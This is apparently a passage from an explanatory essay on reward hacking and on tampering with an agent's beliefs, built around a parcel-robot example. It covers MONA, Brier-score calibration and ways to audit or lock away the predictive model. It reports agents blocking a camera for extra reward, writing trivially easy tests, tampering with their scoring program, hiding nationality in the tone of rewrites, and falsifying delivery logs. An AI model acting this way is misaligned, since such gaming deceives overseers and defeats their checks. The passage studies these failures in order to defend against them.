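Later work kept the emphasis on approval. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later. In one test, an agent must push a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for both, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

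Farquhar and colleagues also had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivially easy tests. Training with MONA gave lower measured scores but better programs. But MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, where they expect monitoring to be enough. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the box result. When it replaced the overseer with a learned model of approval, the agents fell short because training hadn't optimised them enough, not because they had gone back to cheating.

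Recent language models can also earn high observed reward while doing badly at the real task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four of them on text versions of older gridworlds. On a tomato-watering task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the reward it could observe and 3.41 on the hidden measure of real success, a gap consistent with an agent exploiting its own observations. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The prompts didn't state the goal, so some of these gaps may reflect confusion about the task. But the gap widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on observed reward across several of the gridworlds.

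### Scoring confidence against results

An outside judge can also grade the robot's confidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better. An agent that claims 0.9 and succeeds 62 per cent of the time scores

(0.62 × 0.1²) + (0.38 × 0.9²) = 0.314

If it had honestly said 0.62, it would have scored 0.236. In general, if an agent states a credence *c* and succeeds with frequency *s*, its average score is *s*(1 − *s*) + (*c* − *s*)². The first term depends only on the task, and the second is zero only when *c* equals *s*, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

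The parcel robot that trusts good news at 0.95 and bad news at 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.306, which is worse than the honest robot's 0.24. A robot can predict this from its beliefs before the edit, so it would reject the edit if it judged edits by expected Brier score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B with such a score in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model gave an answer and a confidence. Its reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its confidence. A calibrated model whose answer is right with probability *s* has an expected reward of *s* − *s*(1 − *s*) = *s*². This rises with *s*, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of being right.

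The test used questions that require facts from two paragraphs, with one or both of those paragraphs removed from two thirds of the examples. Training on correctness alone gave 63.0 per cent accuracy, and adding the Brier term gave 62.1. The Brier term reduced the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, from 0.37 to 0.03. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, it reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.21, which still leaves plenty of false confidence in situations the designer didn't train for.

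A separate model trained to predict whether the answers were right did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on the original task and 0.24 on the unfamiliar ones. It takes more compute to train and run, but the estimate of success then comes from a different model than the one giving the answers.

The model in these experiments couldn't choose its questions or edit the answer key, but an agent at work in the world may be able to do both. A robot that always succeeds and a robot that always fails can each get a perfect Brier score of 0 if they predict their results with certainty. A robot could therefore jam every parcel, report a credence of 0 in success, and score better than an honest robot on a difficult route.

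Damani and colleagues' reward for correctness removes the incentive to choose certain failure, since *s*² is 0 when failure is certain. This holds for the Brier score but not for the logarithmic score, which penalises a confident mistake without limit. With the logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong would earn 0. Even with the Brier score, the agent gains by choosing easy jobs, so somebody else has to assign them. A job that succeeds 99 per cent of the time is worth 0.98, and one that succeeds 62 per cent of the time is worth 0.38.

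The record needs protecting as well. If the robot claims 0.9 on a hundred parcels, delivers 62, and changes 28 failures to successes in the log, its score becomes 0.09. An inspector could catch this by opening boxes at random. Twenty would usually be enough, because about 18 of them would contain parcels if the 0.9 were accurate, but only about 12 would here.

The score is also misleading when the robot's credence affects the outcome. For the customer whose help makes the chance of success 0.2 + 0.6*c*, the only accurate credence is 0.5, which scores 0.25. Certainty of success scores 0.20, which is better, because the parcel then arrives four times in five. Certainty of failure also scores 0.20, because the customer gives up and the parcel fails to arrive four times in five. A robot seeking the best score would adopt one of these false certainties. Scoring works as intended only when the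 robot's credence can't influence the outcome, or when the customer hasn't seen that credence.

### Comparing forecasts with an unedited copy

A designer can keep a copy of the predictive model from before an edit, give both versions the same raw reports, and compare their forecasts. The designer doesn't need to know the reason for the edit, but the forecasts must be about something checkable, such as what is in the box, because two models may encode the same belief with different numbers.

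Suppose an auditor runs both versions on 100 parcels, with the usual prior of 0.5 and a sensor that is right 60 per cent of the time. Fifty reports are "delivered" and fifty are "not delivered". The old version assigns delivery credences of 0.6 and 0.4 after these reports, so it expects 50 deliveries. The edited version, which gives more weight to good news than bad, assigns 0.95 and 0.5, so it expects 72.5. The auditor can therefore tell before any box is opened that the edit raised expected deliveries by 22.5 without changing how many parcels were delivered. She then has someone else open the boxes and scores both versions.

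The table compares this edit with two that make the model correct. In one, an engineer has fitted a sensor that is right 95 per cent of the time. In the other, she has repaired the chute so that nine parcels in ten get through.

| Change | Old copy expects | Edited model expects | Parcels found | Old copy's Brier score | Edited model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts good news more | 50 | 72.5 | 50 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
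| Better sensor | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Repaired chute | 52 | 90 | 90 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Comparing forecasts alone would give false alarms. After the engineer fits the better sensor, the two versions differ by 0.35 on every parcel, which is more than the average difference between the tampered version and its old copy. An auditor who looked only for a rise in average confidence would clear the new sensor but flag the repaired chute. Honest learning will look suspicious whenever the world has changed in the agent's favour or the old copy was too pessimistic. The auditor should therefore open boxes when the forecasts disagree, and decide the case on the scores.

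That requires a large enough sample of boxes. The tampered model's score is worse by about 0.07 on average, but chance would often hide that gap in a sample of ten. With a hundred boxes, the gap is about two and a half standard errors. For goals that take years to check, the auditor may have only the forecasts, and then she can't tell whether the model is being optimistic or has discovered something.

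Replacing the old copy after every approved edit would keep it up to date, but would let small errors accumulate. If the auditor tolerates a rise of 0.03 each time, ten edits could add 0.3 without triggering an alarm. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in agents that rewrite their own supporting software, where later versions inherit a change that corrupts evaluation, so the damage can compound. An auditor can compare each new version with both the original copy and the latest approved one.

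No one seems to have published a trial of this audit on an agent that edits its own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues tried a frozen model in a related role, with a cautionary result. They trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and used a frozen copy to make the loan decision from the rewritten text. The outcome served as the approval for the rewrite. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the frozen copy responded to the tone.

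An auditor can reduce this risk by using the comparison to accept or reject an edit, and never as a training reward. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest using a tampering detector to decide whether to deploy a system. Even then, an agent that proposes a thousand edits before one passes has in effect searched for weaknesses in the audit.

### Locking the belief system away

The audit also fails if the robot can alter the old copy, so at least that copy should be stored on hardware the robot can't write to. A designer could also put the whole predictive model there. The planner would send it queries and receive forecasts, and only the learning procedure could change what it stores.

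Kumar and colleagues note that many robots already work in an area physically separate from the machines that compute their rewards, and they compare such designs to ordinary computer security. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested language-model agents that build machine-learning systems. The agents tried to tamper with the program that scored them in about half of their runs. Locking that program eliminated the attempts, with a median increase in running time of 25 to 31 per cent. The lock did not stop agents from reading the test data during training, which needed a separate defence.

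An agent's beliefs are harder to protect from tampering than a scoring program, because they have to respond to what the agent sees, and the agent influences what it sees. A robot with a sealed predictive model can still tape over its sensor, choose convenient tests, or feed its own log back in as evidence. Kumar and colleagues discuss learning only from data collected before the agent acts, which would prevent some of this tampering, but they expect real systems to alternate between acting and learning, which makes it possible again. Sealing the model also stops the agent from improving it, so people have to make any improvements.

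Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to design agents that have no reason to tamper. This seems right for the long run, but their guarantees assume that the predictive model is private, which isolation and encryption help to ensure. These defences also protect a well-designed robot from editing itself by accident.
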